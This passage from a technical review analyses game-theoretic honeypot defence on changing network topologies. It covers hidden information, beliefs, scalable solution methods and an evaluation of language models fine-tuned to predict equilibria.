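| Honey-patch | 0 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

None of the participants who took a fake flag realised it until the researchers told them. One then managed to escape from the decoy.

Bhambri and colleagues also built a Markov game. It is zero-sum, so the ordinary minimax strategy is enough, although they describe the solution as a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium. In the version with expert estimates, an attacker facing a honey-patch had a 40% chance of reaching the real flag, but no participant did so. Updating the model with the results barely changed the defence. With γ = 0.95, the probability of honey-patching the first application rose from 0.46 to 0.50.

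They conclude that expert estimates make defenders slightly too optimistic about their payoffs. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the updated model doesn't match the participants' results. It gives attackers success rates of 0.43 and 0.40 against the undefended second and third applications, but participants succeeded in four of six attempts (0.67) and three of five (0.60).

The experiment provides better evidence about what attackers know than about whether they are rational, because the participants tried the applications in a fixed order and could not decline a risky one, which left them few strategic choices to get wrong. The Stackelberg attacker knows how often each decoy is present, whereas the participants did not suspect that there were any. Against such attackers, a defender could rely on decoys more heavily than at equilibrium, much as the average human defence beat the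 game-theoretic one against human attackers in the study by Durkota and colleagues. How long this would work depends on how soon attackers learn that the decoys exist.

### Choosing a concept

Before computing an equilibrium, a defender has to decide what the attacker can observe and which side can commit to a strategy in advance. The entries below assume that both players know the state and each other's payoffs, except for the attacker types in Li and colleagues' work. Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020) develop a Bayesian version for Markov games in which the defender is unsure of the attacker's type, in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games*.

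| Concept | Who commits | What the other side observes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum equilibrium | Nobody needs to | Knowing the probabilities gives the attacker no advantage | Sayed and colleagues |
| Stationary Nash equilibrium | Nobody | No advance sight of the other's strategy; both must expect the same equilibrium | The ransom game |
| Stackelberg, stationary defender leads | Defender, to probabilities for each state | Attacker knows the probabilities but not the current draw | Sengupta and colleagues; Li and colleagues |
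| Stackelberg, defender with memory leads | Defender, to a plan that depends on past events | Attacker knows the plan; defender must see what the attacker did | The mining intruder |
| Feedback Stackelberg, attacker leads | Attacker, one stage at a time | Defender knows the attacker's probabilities before replying | Abuzainab and Saad |

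## Games in which the topology or the attacker is hidden

The basic model assumes that both players see everything except each other's current move. In the 2023 simulations by Sayed and colleagues, even the less informed attacker, who does not anticipate future changes, sees the current graph.

Full observation is the model's strongest assumption. A defender who could follow an intruder from host to host would hardly need honeypots. Khakpour and Parker (2022), in *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis*, call full observation unrealistic because monitoring is expensive and often ineffective. The result that a defender with free moves can ignore uncontrolled changes also depends on this assumption, because it requires both players to know which stage game they are in.

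In games with hidden information, the attacker doesn't see topology changes, the defender doesn't see the attacker, or each side sees only part of what is happening.

### Who knows that a host has left

Suppose that node 2 of the five-node example has left with probability 0.2, and that the players meet for a single stage. A path through a missing node gives both players nothing. An attacker who knows that node 2 has gone can therefore avoid the honeypot by trying a broken path, so the graph without node 2 is worth 0 to the defender here, instead of 907. The defender's best mixture and expected payoff depend on who knows whether node 2 is still there:

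| Who knows | Probability of a honeypot on 1→3 | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.31 if node 2 is present, at least 0.40 if it has left | −101 |
| Only the defender | 0.21 if node 2 is present, 1 if it has left | −41 |
| Only the attacker | 0.31 | −126 |
| Neither | 0.32 | −108 |

The defender does best when only it knows the topology. The attacker then takes the path 0→1→3 a third of the time, even when that is the only path left and a honeypot is certain to be on it.

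### Beliefs

A belief is the probability distribution that a player assigns to the possible states, given everything the player has seen. In the example, the attacker's belief is a single number, the probability that node 2 has left, which starts at 0.2.

Now suppose that the game continues and that the attacker learns after each stage where the honeypot was. If it was on 1→3, the attacker can reason as follows. The defender always puts it there if node 2 has left, and does so with probability 0.21 if node 2 is present. By Bayes' rule, the probability that node 2 has left is therefore

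0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.21) = 0.54.

If node 2 leaves for good with probability 0.1 per stage, the attacker starts the next stage believing that node 2 is absent with probability 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.1 ≈ 0.59. If the honeypot was on 2→3 or 2→4, node 2 must have been present, and this probability is 0.1.

Gensbittel and Renault (2018), in *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides*, update the belief in the same two steps, applying Bayes' rule and then the transition matrix. To apply Bayes' rule, the attacker must know the defender's strategy, as it does in equilibrium. If the defender placed the honeypot with the same probabilities in both states, its position would reveal nothing about the state, and only the transition matrix would change the attacker's belief.

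### The informed player's dilemma

A defender who acts on private information about the topology reveals some of it to the attacker. Markov chain games, which Renault introduced in 2006, isolate this problem. The state changes according to fixed probabilities that the players' actions don't affect, and only one player sees it. Both players see all past actions, but the uninformed player doesn't see the payoffs, because they would reveal the state.

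Bressaud and Quas (2014), in *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information*, study Renault's simplest example, which fits a small communications problem. At each stage, only one of a defender's two radio links works. The defender sends a message over one link, and the attacker jams one. The defender earns 1 if the message goes over the working link and the attacker has jammed the other. The attacker sees which link the defender used but not whether the message arrived. The working link stays the same from one stage to the next with probability p.

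If the defender always uses the working link, the attacker learns which link worked last time and jams it. The defender then succeeds only when the link has just changed, which happens with probability 1 − p. If the defender ignores its information and picks a link at random, it succeeds a quarter of the time. The average payoffs per stage are:

| p | Always use the working link | Ignore the information | Best strategy |
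|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The defender can use its information freely when p = 0.5, because knowing which link worked before doesn't help predict which one works now. If p = 1, the working link never changes, so using the information even once can permanently reveal it.

Between these extremes, the best strategy is to use the information but sometimes waste a message. Suppose p = 0.6 and the attacker believes that link 1 works with probability 0.6. If link 2 works, the defender uses it. If link 1 works, the defender uses it two-thirds of the time and otherwise sends the message over the dead link 2. A message then goes over a working link 1 with probability 0.4 and over a working link 2 with the same probability, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing one link over the other. If the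 attacker sees the defender use link 2, its belief that link 1 works falls from 0.60 to 0.47 for the next stage. It would have fallen to 0.40 if the defender never wasted a message.

The defender cannot affect which link works and incurs no penalty for switching, so with full information a myopic policy would be optimal. Here the defender has to plan ahead because its actions change the attacker's belief, which is in effect part of the state.

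Even this small game is hard to solve. Hörner, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille found that the value is p/(4p − 1) for p between 1/2 and 2/3. Bressaud and Quas proved that the same type of strategy stays optimal up to p = 0.719 and fails at a value just below 0.733. It is optimal again at an isolated point near 0.759. An attack graph with dozens of states is unlikely to have a simple solution.

### When to hide a change

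More general results exist for games whose stages are very short compared with the time between changes. *Markov games with frequent actions and incomplete information* (Cardaliaguet, Rainer and colleagues, 2013) characterises the value in this limit. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) turns that characterisation into an algorithm that finds the value and the informed player's best strategy in finitely many steps for games with two states.

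The algorithm starts from u(b), the value of the one-shot game when neither player knows the state and both assign probability b to the first state. If the informed player hides its information, it earns u(b) at each moment, and the other player's belief b drifts towards the long-run share of time that the game spends in the first state. The informed player can instead act so that the belief jumps to one of two other values. The best strategy divides the possible beliefs into intervals, and in each interval the informed player either hides or reveals information.

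Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues work through three examples in which the second state is permanent, like the departure of a host that never returns:

- With u(b) = b(1 − b), which is also the function for the radio links, the curve bends downwards (it is concave). Uncertainty helps the informed player, who should never reveal anything.
- With u(b) = −b(1 − b), the curve bends upwards (it is convex). Uncertainty hurts the informed player, who should reveal the state at every stage.
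- The third function bends in different ways in different places, and the informed player should reveal part of the information.

In the third example, suppose the host is present at first and both players know it. The informed player reacts as soon as the host leaves, but sometimes bluffs by reacting while the host is still present. At any moment, a bluff is about three-quarters as likely as a real departure, so after seeing a reaction, the other player believes with probability 0.43 that the host is still there. The informed player then reveals nothing until this belief falls to 1/3, which takes about a quarter of the host's average stay. From then on, if the host has left, the informed player reveals this at a random moment.

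The same test applies to the five-node example. Let b be the probability that node 2 is still present. If nobody knows whether it is, the defender's value is u(b) = 758/(2 + b) − 379, which is −126 at b = 1 and 0 at b = 0. Because u is convex, the defender should reveal every departure when stages are short. At b = 0.5, for example, hiding the topology gives −76 per stage, while revealing it gives −63 on average. To hide it, the defender would have to use the same mixture whether or not node 2 was there, and so would often put the honeypot beside a node that had left.

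In this example, the defender therefore gains nothing from the attacker's ignorance of the topology when stages are short, although it gained 60 in a single stage (−41 instead of −101). When stages are long, the defender keeps some of this advantage, because a departure can surprise the attacker before any honeypot placement reveals it. The defender also keeps more of the advantage if the attacker learns a honeypot's position only by touching the honeypot.

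Shaiderman (2025), in *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value*, proved that increasing the discount factor γ doesn't raise the informed player's value per stage either, if the starting belief matches the long-run distribution of the states. With the radio links and p = 0.6, the value falls from 0.50 when only the first stage counts to 0.43 in the long run. The proof uses a game in which the uninformed player's memory is erased at random times. A higher γ corresponds to rarer erasures, which cannot hurt the uninformed player, who could always ignore what they remember. From other starting beliefs, the value can rise with γ.

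### A defender who cannot see the attacker

In most intrusions, the attacker knows more than the defender. A one-sided partially observable stochastic game models this situation. The attacker sees the state and the full history, while the defender gets only a limited signal after each stage. Assuming that the attacker sees everything is cautious because, as Khakpour and Parker note, a defence that achieves its goal against such an attacker also achieves it against one who sees less.

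Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2019), in *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, build such a game for lateral movement. The network is a directed graph without cycles, with one entry node and one target. The state is the set of infected hosts, which the defender can't see. At each stage:

1. The defender puts a honeypot on one edge.
2. The attacker chooses a path to the target from any host it has infected.
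3. If the path avoids the honeypot, the attacker reaches the target and the game ends.
4. If the path crosses the honeypot, the defender gets an alarm and the attacker stops there. The attacker keeps every host it has infected, including the one at the end of that edge.
5. The defender can then move the honeypot, and the attacker can choose a new path.

Each edge the attacker uses has a cost, which is higher for the edge with the honeypot. The defender's payoff is the attacker's total cost, so the honeypot serves to delay the attacker and raise that cost. In the experiments, the edge from host 3 to host 5 has a cost of 2 without a honeypot and 10 with one.

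The defender learns from an alarm where the attacker is, but not how it got there. Suppose the routes through nodes 1 and 2 meet at node 3, and the honeypot is on the edge from node 3 towards the target. If the attacker goes through node 1 with probability 0.4 and through node 2 with probability 0.6, an alarm does not change these probabilities, so the defender still does not know which of the two nodes is infected. This matters if node 2 has another route to the target, because the attacker can go back and use it.

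The value of this game is a function of the defender's belief. It satisfies an equation like Shapley's, with the belief in place of the state and the next belief depending on whether there was an alarm. For any fixed plan, the defender's expected payoff is an average over the possible states, weighted by the belief, so it is linear in the belief. The value at each belief is the payoff of the best plan there, which makes the value function convex. The solution algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on this function and narrows the gap at the beliefs that matter most.

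The number of possible sets of infected hosts is the main obstacle. With n hosts, the game has 2ⁿ⁻² + 1 states (513 for 11 hosts and 32,769 for 17), and a full belief assigns a probability to each state. Horák and colleagues replace these with one probability per host, that the host is infected.

This shorter description omits how infections on different hosts are correlated. In the example above, exactly one of nodes 1 and 2 is infected, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The same two numbers also fit a case in which both are infected with probability 0.4, only node 2 with probability 0.2, and neither with probability 0.4. The method lets the attacker choose whichever matching case is worst for the defender, so the value it computes is never higher than the true value.

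On random graphs, the older method exhausted a computer's 32 GB of memory in half of the cases with 11 hosts. The compact method needed less than 1 GB even for the hardest cases with 17 hosts, although the older method could be faster on small graphs. For graphs of 5 to 10 hosts, the compact method's loss in value was at most about 1% in 100 cases of each size. The loss on larger graphs, where the compact method is needed, is unknown because there is no exact solution to compare with.

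The model simplifies detection. Honeypots never fail, and an attacker who avoids them reaches the target within the same stage, so the defender never has to consider whether an undetected attacker is waiting in the network. The graph also stays fixed. If hosts could leave as well, the compact description of a 20-host network would need 40 numbers instead of billions, but it would not capture any connection between departures and infections.

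Khakpour and Parker generate an attack graph with MulVAL and build a game in which the defender does not see some of the attacker's actions. They convert it into a fully observed game that existing software can solve without using beliefs. They prove that a defence found this way is valid in the original game, provided the defender can observe whatever triggers its responses and its goal is of a suitable type. The conversion also made the analysis considerably faster on a real network.

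*Ask the Expert* (2026) gives the defender delayed and partial information from alerts and network traffic. The attacker follows one of two fixed routines: heading straight for the most important server or sweeping through one part of the network after another. Because the attacker is fixed, the game becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, in which only the defender makes decisions, based on its belief about the hidden state. This is easier to solve than a game, but the resulting defence may fail against an attacker who adapts.

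### A defender with no observations

Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, study a defender that learns nothing before it must act again, for example because the sensors' reports arrive too late. The defender can't update its belief about the attacker's location, so it treats the attacker as equally likely to be at any non-target node. It protects a fixed number of nodes and is certain to catch an attacker who enters one of them.

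The defender returns at random times, and the attacker moves in between. In the experiments, the attacker makes an average of two moves between visits. It completes at least n moves before the next visit with probability (2/3)ⁿ, which is 44% for two moves and 13% for five. The attacker solves a Markov decision process to find the route with the best chance of reaching a target in time.

Kouam and Rass compare three assumptions about what the attacker knows. In the Stackelberg version, the attacker sees exactly which nodes are protected. In the blind version, it considers every placement equally likely. In the third, its belief is drawn at random from a distribution that the defender has shaped by selectively leaking information.

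They use attack graphs of two industrial robots and of Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application made up of many small services. With five protected nodes, the attacker's chances of success on the two larger graphs were:

| Attack graph | Nodes | Edges | Optimised defence | Guarding the shortest paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiR100, a mobile robot | 16 | 24 | 0.025 | 0.167 |
| Unguard | 33 | 57 | 0.09 | 0.275 |

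On the MiR100 graph, all three versions choose the same five nodes. Many entry nodes have only one route to a given target, and one node lies on most of the important routes. The attacker therefore has the same best move in nearly every position, whatever it believes about the defence.

Unguard has four largely separate lines of attack, and no single node blocks them all. The attacker's best route therefore depends on where it expects the sensors to be, and the three versions choose different placements. The best nodes to protect are those shared by several lines of attack, such as a database on two of them. Against attackers with uncertain beliefs, the Stackelberg placement does worse than one planned for those beliefs. On the smallest graph, which has nine nodes and represents a robot arm, the optimised defence protects the nodes nearest the targets and again beats the simple rules.

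Kouam and Rass conclude that strategic planning helps most on the complex Unguard graph. However, the ratio of improvement over guarding the shortest paths is larger on MiR100, at nearly seven, than on Unguard, at three. Both ratios compare an optimised defence with a simple rule, so they don't show how much the assumption about the attacker's knowledge matters.

The defender also isn't allowed to randomise, on the ground that administrators need clear instructions. This restriction makes an informed attacker look more dangerous than it has to be. In the paper's small example, an attacker has two short routes, each with a 0.80 chance of success, and a longer one with a 0.35 chance. The defender can protect one node. If the defender protects one short route, an attacker who sees this takes the other and succeeds with probability 0.80. If the defender instead used a secret coin toss to choose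 which short route to protect, the attacker would succeed with probability 0.40, even if it knew about the coin.

Deception could help the defender even more. If the attacker believes that one short route is more likely to be protected, it takes the other, where the defender can place the sensor. (In the paper, the attacker takes the route it considers better protected, which must be a mistake.) The deception works only as long as the attacker doesn't suspect that the leak was deliberate.

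### When neither side sees everything

The problem becomes simpler again if neither player can see the topology and both have the same information. Gensbittel and Renault show that a belief follows the transition probabilities when nobody's actions reveal anything. The players' actions then affect neither the topology nor the belief. Both players can average the payoffs over the possible graphs and play the equilibrium of that average game, and a defender who can move honeypots freely doesn't need to plan beyond the current stage.

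In the five-node example, suppose node 2 is present at first and leaves with probability 0.1 per stage. The probability of a honeypot on 1→3 should then rise slowly, from 0.31 towards 0.40, as it becomes more likely that node 2 has gone. This assumes the players learn nothing from the results of earlier attacks. If the attacker learns from a failed attack that a host is missing, the two sides no longer hold the same belief about the topology.

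A noisy map of the topology changes the belief without settling the question. Suppose there is a 0.1 probability that node 2 has left. A scan fails to find a host that is present 5% of the time, and it still lists a departed host 20% of the time. If the scan doesn't find node 2, the probability that it has left rises to

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64.

If both players see this scan, the defender's best mixture puts the honeypot on 1→3 with probability 0.36 and gives an expected payoff of −58. A defender who assumes the scan is correct always puts it there. An attacker who expects this takes a path through node 2, which is still open with probability 0.36, and the defender's expected payoff falls to −231. If the attacker knows the true topology and the defender has only the scan, the defender can still guarantee an expected payoff of −68. In this example, the defender loses far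 more by trusting the scan too much than by facing a better-informed attacker.

The hardest case is when each player has private information. The defender then needs beliefs about the state, about what the attacker believes, about what the attacker thinks the defender believes, and so on. Horák and colleagues chose a one-sided game to avoid this.

Gensbittel and Renault study a special case in which each player privately watches its own Markov chain and the two chains are independent. For example, the defender might see which hosts are online, while the attacker sees which of its stolen passwords still work. They prove that the average value approaches a limit as the game gets longer. If both chains keep returning to every state without following a fixed cycle, this limit doesn't depend on the initial beliefs, because old information becomes useless. The limit is hard to calculate, and the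 independence assumption rules out treating the attacker's foothold as a private state, because the foothold depends on what both players do.

More realistic models drop these restrictions and rely on simulation. In *CyGym* (2025), neither player sees the whole state of the network, and only the attacker knows which machines it has compromised. Both know the probabilities used to generate the network and its devices. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) likewise lets each player base its actions on its own observations.

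## Solving the game on large networks, exactly and with learned models

On a small network, a computer solves the stage game in a fraction of a second. Large networks are harder because their payoff tables are bigger, with a row for every honeypot placement and a column for every attack path.

### Where the cost comes from

Suppose an entry node leads to five layers of ten hosts each, every host links to every host in the next layer, and the last layer leads to one target. This network has only 52 nodes and 420 edges but 10⁵ = 100,000 attack paths, and a sixth layer would bring the total to a million. If the defender places honeypots on edges, there are 421 possible placements with at most one honeypot, 88,411 with at most two, and about 12.3 million with at most three. The payoff table for at most two honeypots has 8.8 billion entries.

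In their 2026 paper, Sayed and colleagues derive the cost of solving the game again after a host leaves. Apart from constants and slowly growing factors, it is

((nk)^H + P)^ω,

where n is the number of hosts, k the average number of links per host, H the number of honeypots and P the number of attack paths. The exponent ω, which lies between 2 and 2.373, describes how the time to solve a linear program grows with its size. If placements far outnumber paths, doubling the number of hosts multiplies the cost by about 5 with one honeypot, 27 with two and 139 with three.

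A Markov game repeats this work for every attack graph it includes. In 2023, Sayed and colleagues found that the runtime rose exponentially with network size when any intermediate node could leave. The compact state space, which ignores departures of nodes that are not on an attack path, cut the runtime by 44% for a network of 100 nodes and two honeypots. This saving is modest because, by the formula above, a network with 13% more hosts would cancel it out, even without counting the extra states. In the game as printed, the defender can save far more by solving only the current graph, because planning for uncontrolled changes does not alter where to place honeypots that can be moved freely.

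### One probability per edge

The formula for the computation required describes a method that lists every placement, but the defender does not have to use it. *Decomposition of Probability Marginals for Security Games in Max-Flow/Min-Cut Systems* (2022) studies a related game in which a defender inspects a random set of network links. The defender computes one probability for each link, rather than one for every possible set, and then converts the link probabilities into a random choice of sets.

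The same idea works for the honeypot game because its payoff adds up edge by edge. Let ρ(e) be the probability that edge e has a honeypot. An attacker who takes e into a node worth v then changes the defender's expected payoff by

−Esc · v + (Cap + Esc) · v · ρ(e) + C_a.

The defender's payoff also falls by C_d times the sum of all the ρ(e). The payoffs depend on the mixture of placements only through the ρ(e), so the linear program needs only one unknown per edge. Each ρ(e) is between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most H.

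With two honeypots on the full graph of the five-node example, there are 16 placements but only five edge probabilities. The solution puts a honeypot on 1→3 with probability 0.644 and on 2→3 and 2→4 with probability 0.678 each. The value of the game is about 372, compared with −126 for one honeypot. To turn these probabilities into placements, the defender can lay them end to end along a line of length 2, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and put honeypots on the edges at that point and one unit further on. A draw of 0.5, for instance, puts them on 1→3 and 2→4.

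If the attack graph has no cycles, the defender doesn't need to list the paths either. For each node, the program includes one more unknown, the lowest payoff that an attacker at that node can still force on the defender. Each edge adds one constraint linking its two nodes. The solution is exact, and the layered network needs 471 unknowns however many honeypots the defender has.

In a graph with cycles, the attacker's best path can be hard to find, because an attacker who gains from every node has a reason to take long detours. The method may then have to list the paths, though it still doesn't have to list the placements. It also requires that the attack continue after the attacker hits a honeypot. If the first honeypot ends the attack, a second one further along the path matters only when the attacker has missed the first, so with two or more honeypots the expected payoff is no longer a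 sum over edges.

### Active Directory graphs with changing log-ins

In *Catch Me if You Can*, Ngo, Guo and Nguyen (2023) study much larger graphs, whose log-in edges appear and disappear. Their defender chooses a fixed set of nodes for its honeypots. It faces the two extreme types of attacker described earlier: a "simple" one, who takes a random shortest path to the top-level administrator account, and a "competent" one, who sees every honeypot. The defender minimises the attackers' average success rate over all entry nodes, and can weight the two types by how common it expects each to be.

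Ngo and colleagues solve this problem with a mixed-integer program, which is like a linear program except that some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each node has an unknown that is 1 if it holds a honeypot and 0 otherwise. To avoid listing paths, the program counts them backwards from the goal. In the five-node example, treating nodes 3 and 4 as a single goal, node 1 has one path to the goal, node 2 has two, and the entry node has the sum, three. A honeypot on node 2 sets that node's count to zero and leaves the entry node with one of its three paths open, so a simple attacker succeeds a third of the time. For the competent attacker, the program records only whether each node still has an open path to the goal. The entry node does, through node 1.

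Ngo and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for the simple attacker. Their reduction from finding cliques in a graph implies the same for the competent one. Active Directory graphs are still quick to solve in practice because they resemble trees. The largest one, a synthetic graph modelled on a university's network, has about 137,000 nodes and 1.4 million edges. With ten honeypots, the program took 15 seconds to find the best plan against the simple attacker, who still succeeded 60% of the time. A greedy rule that repeatedly picks the node that lies on the largest number of shortest paths did equally well on this graph in 4 seconds. Ten honeypots could not cut off the competent attacker from any entry node.

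All of these results are for a static graph. The tests with changing log-ins used much smaller graphs. In the main one, with 1,624 nodes, each log-in edge was present in a given snapshot with probability 0.5, and the defender had 20 honeypots. The program for changing graphs combines many snapshots and requires one placement for all of them. Ngo and colleagues drew 5,000 snapshots for planning and tested each plan on 100,000 others. Combining all 5,000 in one program would take too long, so they compared several shortcuts:

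| Plan based on | Simple attacker's success | Competent attacker's success | Time for the simple-attacker plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One snapshot | 0.796 | 0.972 | 2 s |
| 100 random snapshots | 0.733 | 0.889 | 174 s |
| 100 representative snapshots | 0.733 | 0.889 | 1,062 s |
| A vote among plans for batches of 100 | 0.729 | 0.889 | 9,643 s |
| Lower bound for any fixed plan | 0.724 | 0.889 | – |

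To find representative snapshots, they solve each snapshot separately and group those in which the attacker succeeds from similar entry nodes. The vote places honeypots on the nodes that the batches' plans choose most often. Neither refinement adds much. Against the simple attacker, using 100 random snapshots gives about 95% of the vote's improvement in under 2% of the computing time.

Ngo and colleagues analysed 102 days of log-in records from an organisation with 270 users and 338 computers, and found that log-in edges do not switch on and off independently: most are strongly correlated with at least one other. They mapped the records onto a synthetic graph of 2,624 nodes, planned the defence using roughly the first ten days, and tested it on the rest. With ten honeypots, attackers succeeded 5.83% of the time on average. The plan did worse during working hours, when more users were logged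 in, and in the sixth week, during a burst of new user–computer pairs that were not in the planning data. They suggested recomputing the plan periodically.

They report a gap of 0.049 between this plan and the optimum. If this is a difference in success rates, the best fixed plan would let through only about 1% of attackers, and the plan they found is much further from optimal than it appears from the small gap.

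### What a fixed placement gives up

A Markov game would let the defender move the honeypots when the graph changes. Suppose that in the five-node example node 2 is absent half the time, the attacker is simple, and the defender has one honeypot to place at node 1 or node 2. The best fixed plan is to guard node 1. The attacker then succeeds two-thirds of the time on the full graph and never when node 2 is absent, or one-third of the time overall. If the defender instead guards node 2 when it is present and node 1 otherwise, the attacker's overall success rate halves to one-sixth.

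The Active Directory study doesn't measure this loss. Its lower bound allows a different plan for each batch of 50 snapshots, but the same plan must be used for all 50 snapshots in a batch. Using batches of one snapshot would show what a defender could achieve by moving the honeypots after every change.

The fixed plan also leaves out randomisation and strategic timing. The simple attacker follows a set rule and the competent one sees every honeypot, so random placement would surprise neither. Ngo and colleagues motivate their work with an intruder who waits for a rare administrator log-in, but their objective averages over snapshots, so a rare log-in barely affects it. That average suits an intruder who strikes at a random time. To defend against one who waits, the program would have to minimise the success rate in the worst snapshot.

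In return, the defender doesn't need to know the transition probabilities or which users are logged in, and never has to move a honeypot. For an administrator with thousands of computers, these may be good reasons to accept a higher success rate for the attacker.

### Training language models to predict equilibria

Sayed and colleagues (2026) solve many small games in advance and train a language model to predict the equilibrium, so the defender needs no solver once the network is in use.

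They generated random networks of 8 to 25 nodes, removed each intermediate node in turn, and solved the resulting game with one honeypot by linear programming. This produced 3,015 examples from 264 graphs, split into 1,047 for training, 444 for validation and 1,524 for testing. The model receives the graph, the removed node, the possible placements, the attack paths and the payoff for each pair of placement and path. It returns a probability for each placement.

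The main measure is exploitability, the amount by which a strategy falls short of the game's value when the attacker responds optimally. For scale, catching an intruder at a target worth 100, rather than missing the intruder, is worth 1,500. The experiments covered six open-weight models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning, and four small proprietary models without fine-tuning: OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and Nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. An "on-path" removal deletes a node that lay on an attack path, and an "off-path" removal leaves every attack path intact.

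| Method | Exploitability | On-path removals | Off-path removals | Valid outputs | Seconds per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 9 | 7 | 11 | 100% | 0.1 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 217 | 433 | 91 | 72% | 2.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 257 | 480 | 128 | 72% | 2.1 |
| Other four fine-tuned models | 330–522 | 510–585 | 224–486 | 31–61% | 2.2–20.5 |
| Uniform placement | 480 | 451 | 497 | 100% | under 0.001 |
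| Four small proprietary models | 511–541 | 488–579 | 499–535 | 43–62% | 1.3–3.3 |
| Six open-weight models, not fine-tuned | 588–867 | 482–532 | 633–1,083 | 9–35% | 2.6–10.4 |
| Honeypots at the most central edges | 636 | 563 | 679 | 100% | under 0.001 |

Fine-tuning reduced exploitability for all six language models. Five of them then did better than uniform placement, in which every edge is equally likely to get the honeypot, and none did so without fine-tuning. The best model, Mistral-7B, closed a little over half of the gap between uniform placement and the linear program. The linear program was still far more accurate than any of the models and 13 times as fast as the fastest one.

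The proprietary models are their developers' cheaper products, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. A model that can run code could also run the linear program.

### Do the models solve the game or remember it?

Sayed and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught the models which removals matter, because the fine-tuned models do much better on off-path removals. The same results also support a less favourable reading. For on-path removals, which change the game, Mistral barely beats uniform placement (433 against 451), and the other five fine-tuned models do worse than uniform placement. Fine-tuning made three of the six models worse on these removals. About 97% of Mistral's advantage over uniform placement comes from removals that don't change the game.

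On-path removals should not be harder for a model that could solve the game, because the prompt describes the network after the removal, and a network with fewer attack paths is, if anything, simpler. Uniform placement and the linear program both do slightly better on these cases.

The way the researchers split the data may explain this. They pooled the examples from all graphs and assigned each one separately to training or testing, so the same graph can appear in both sets. Removing a node that is on no attack path leaves the equilibrium unchanged, so all such removals from one graph have essentially the same answer. An average graph has about eleven examples, seven of them off-path. With 35% of examples used for training, there is roughly a 90% chance that the training set contains at least one other off-path example from the same graph as a given off-path test example. A model could therefore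 score well on these removals by recalling the answer for that graph. This would help much less with on-path removals, since each tends to create a new game.

The test cannot determine whether the models memorised the answers. Putting all the examples from each graph in either the training set or the test set would show whether they did.

Validation loss measures how well a model predicts the text of the correct answer. It was lowest after 17 to 27 passes through the data, yet the models were less exploitable after all 50. Across the six models, those with lower validation loss tended to be more exploitable, although six models are too few to establish a trend. Part of the reason is that the loss compares digits. A model that writes 0.34 instead of 0.31 gets a digit wrong but loses little payoff, while a model that formats its answer perfectly but puts the honeypot on the wrong edge can lose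 hundreds.

### Invalid outputs and faulty labels

Even the best fine-tuned models failed to return a valid probability distribution in 28% of cases. Some lists had the wrong length, others did not add up to 1, and some outputs were unreadable. Sayed and colleagues scored the outputs without repairing them, which shows how often the models fail but makes the average exploitability hard to interpret. For example, a list of zeros would get a payoff of 0 on the full five-node graph and appear to beat the equilibrium value of −126. A list that adds up to more than 1 can make a loss look larger. Sayed and colleagues do not report the average for valid outputs alone. They recommend restricting the model's output to valid distributions or checking each answer, which should help more than extra training data.

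The faulty sample strategy for the five-node network without node 1 guarantees −118 instead of 107, so the training labels may be wrong too. Its exploitability is 225, which is worse than the 100 from placing uniformly over the three remaining edges. The sample also lists the five placements and three paths from before node 1 was removed, but its answer has only three probabilities. If the real prompts had the same mismatch, that would help explain why models returned lists of the wrong length.

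The linear program's exploitability should be almost exactly zero. Rounding is a more likely cause of the reported 9 than solver tolerance, which is the paper's explanation, because solvers are normally far more precise than that. The sample's probabilities have two decimals, and an error of 0.005 on an edge into a target can cause a loss of 7.5. An error of that size would not affect the ranking of the methods. But if many labels were as wrong as the printed one, the models would have learned from bad examples. The linear program's low score suggests that most labels were better.

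### The speed argument

Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that their models are slower than the solver on the games they tested. They argue that the models will be faster on larger games, because the solver's computation grows exponentially with the number of honeypots, while the model's depends only on the length of its prompt and answer. By their formula, the linear program would take as long as Mistral on a network about four times as large, assuming one honeypot and ignoring the growth in paths.

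The argument assumes that the prompt describes only the graph and the answer lists only the placements with positive probability. In the tests, however, the prompts listed every placement, path and payoff, and the models had to give a number for every placement. With two honeypots on the layered network, such a prompt would contain 8.8 billion payoffs. A model given only the graph would have to work out the payoffs itself, and nobody has tested how well models do this.

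The comparison also uses a solver that lists every placement. With one probability per edge, the exact solution too avoids a problem size that grows exponentially with the number of honeypots. The number of paths can still be a problem in graphs with cycles, and a learned model might be useful there. It would have to be tested on such graphs, with several honeypots and against solvers that avoid unnecessary listing.

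### When a single-state equilibrium is the right target

The models learn the equilibrium of the current graph and ignore future graphs. This target is right when neither player controls the transitions, both players can see the graph, payoffs depend only on the current graph and actions, and honeypots can be moved freely. Myopic play is optimal under these conditions, so a label that included look-ahead would give the same strategy.

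Otherwise, the labels have to come from the full game. If moving a honeypot reduces the defender's payoff, the model's inputs must include the honeypot's current location, the probability of each change and the discount factor. If the intruder keeps its foothold, the inputs must include which machines it holds, or at least the defender's beliefs about them. For each training example, the researchers would first compute the values of the future states and then solve the matrix game that includes them.

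Even with the right target, errors add up over time. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a strategy with an exploitability of 217 at every stage can increase the defender's total discounted loss by up to 2,170.

### Reinforcement learning across topologies

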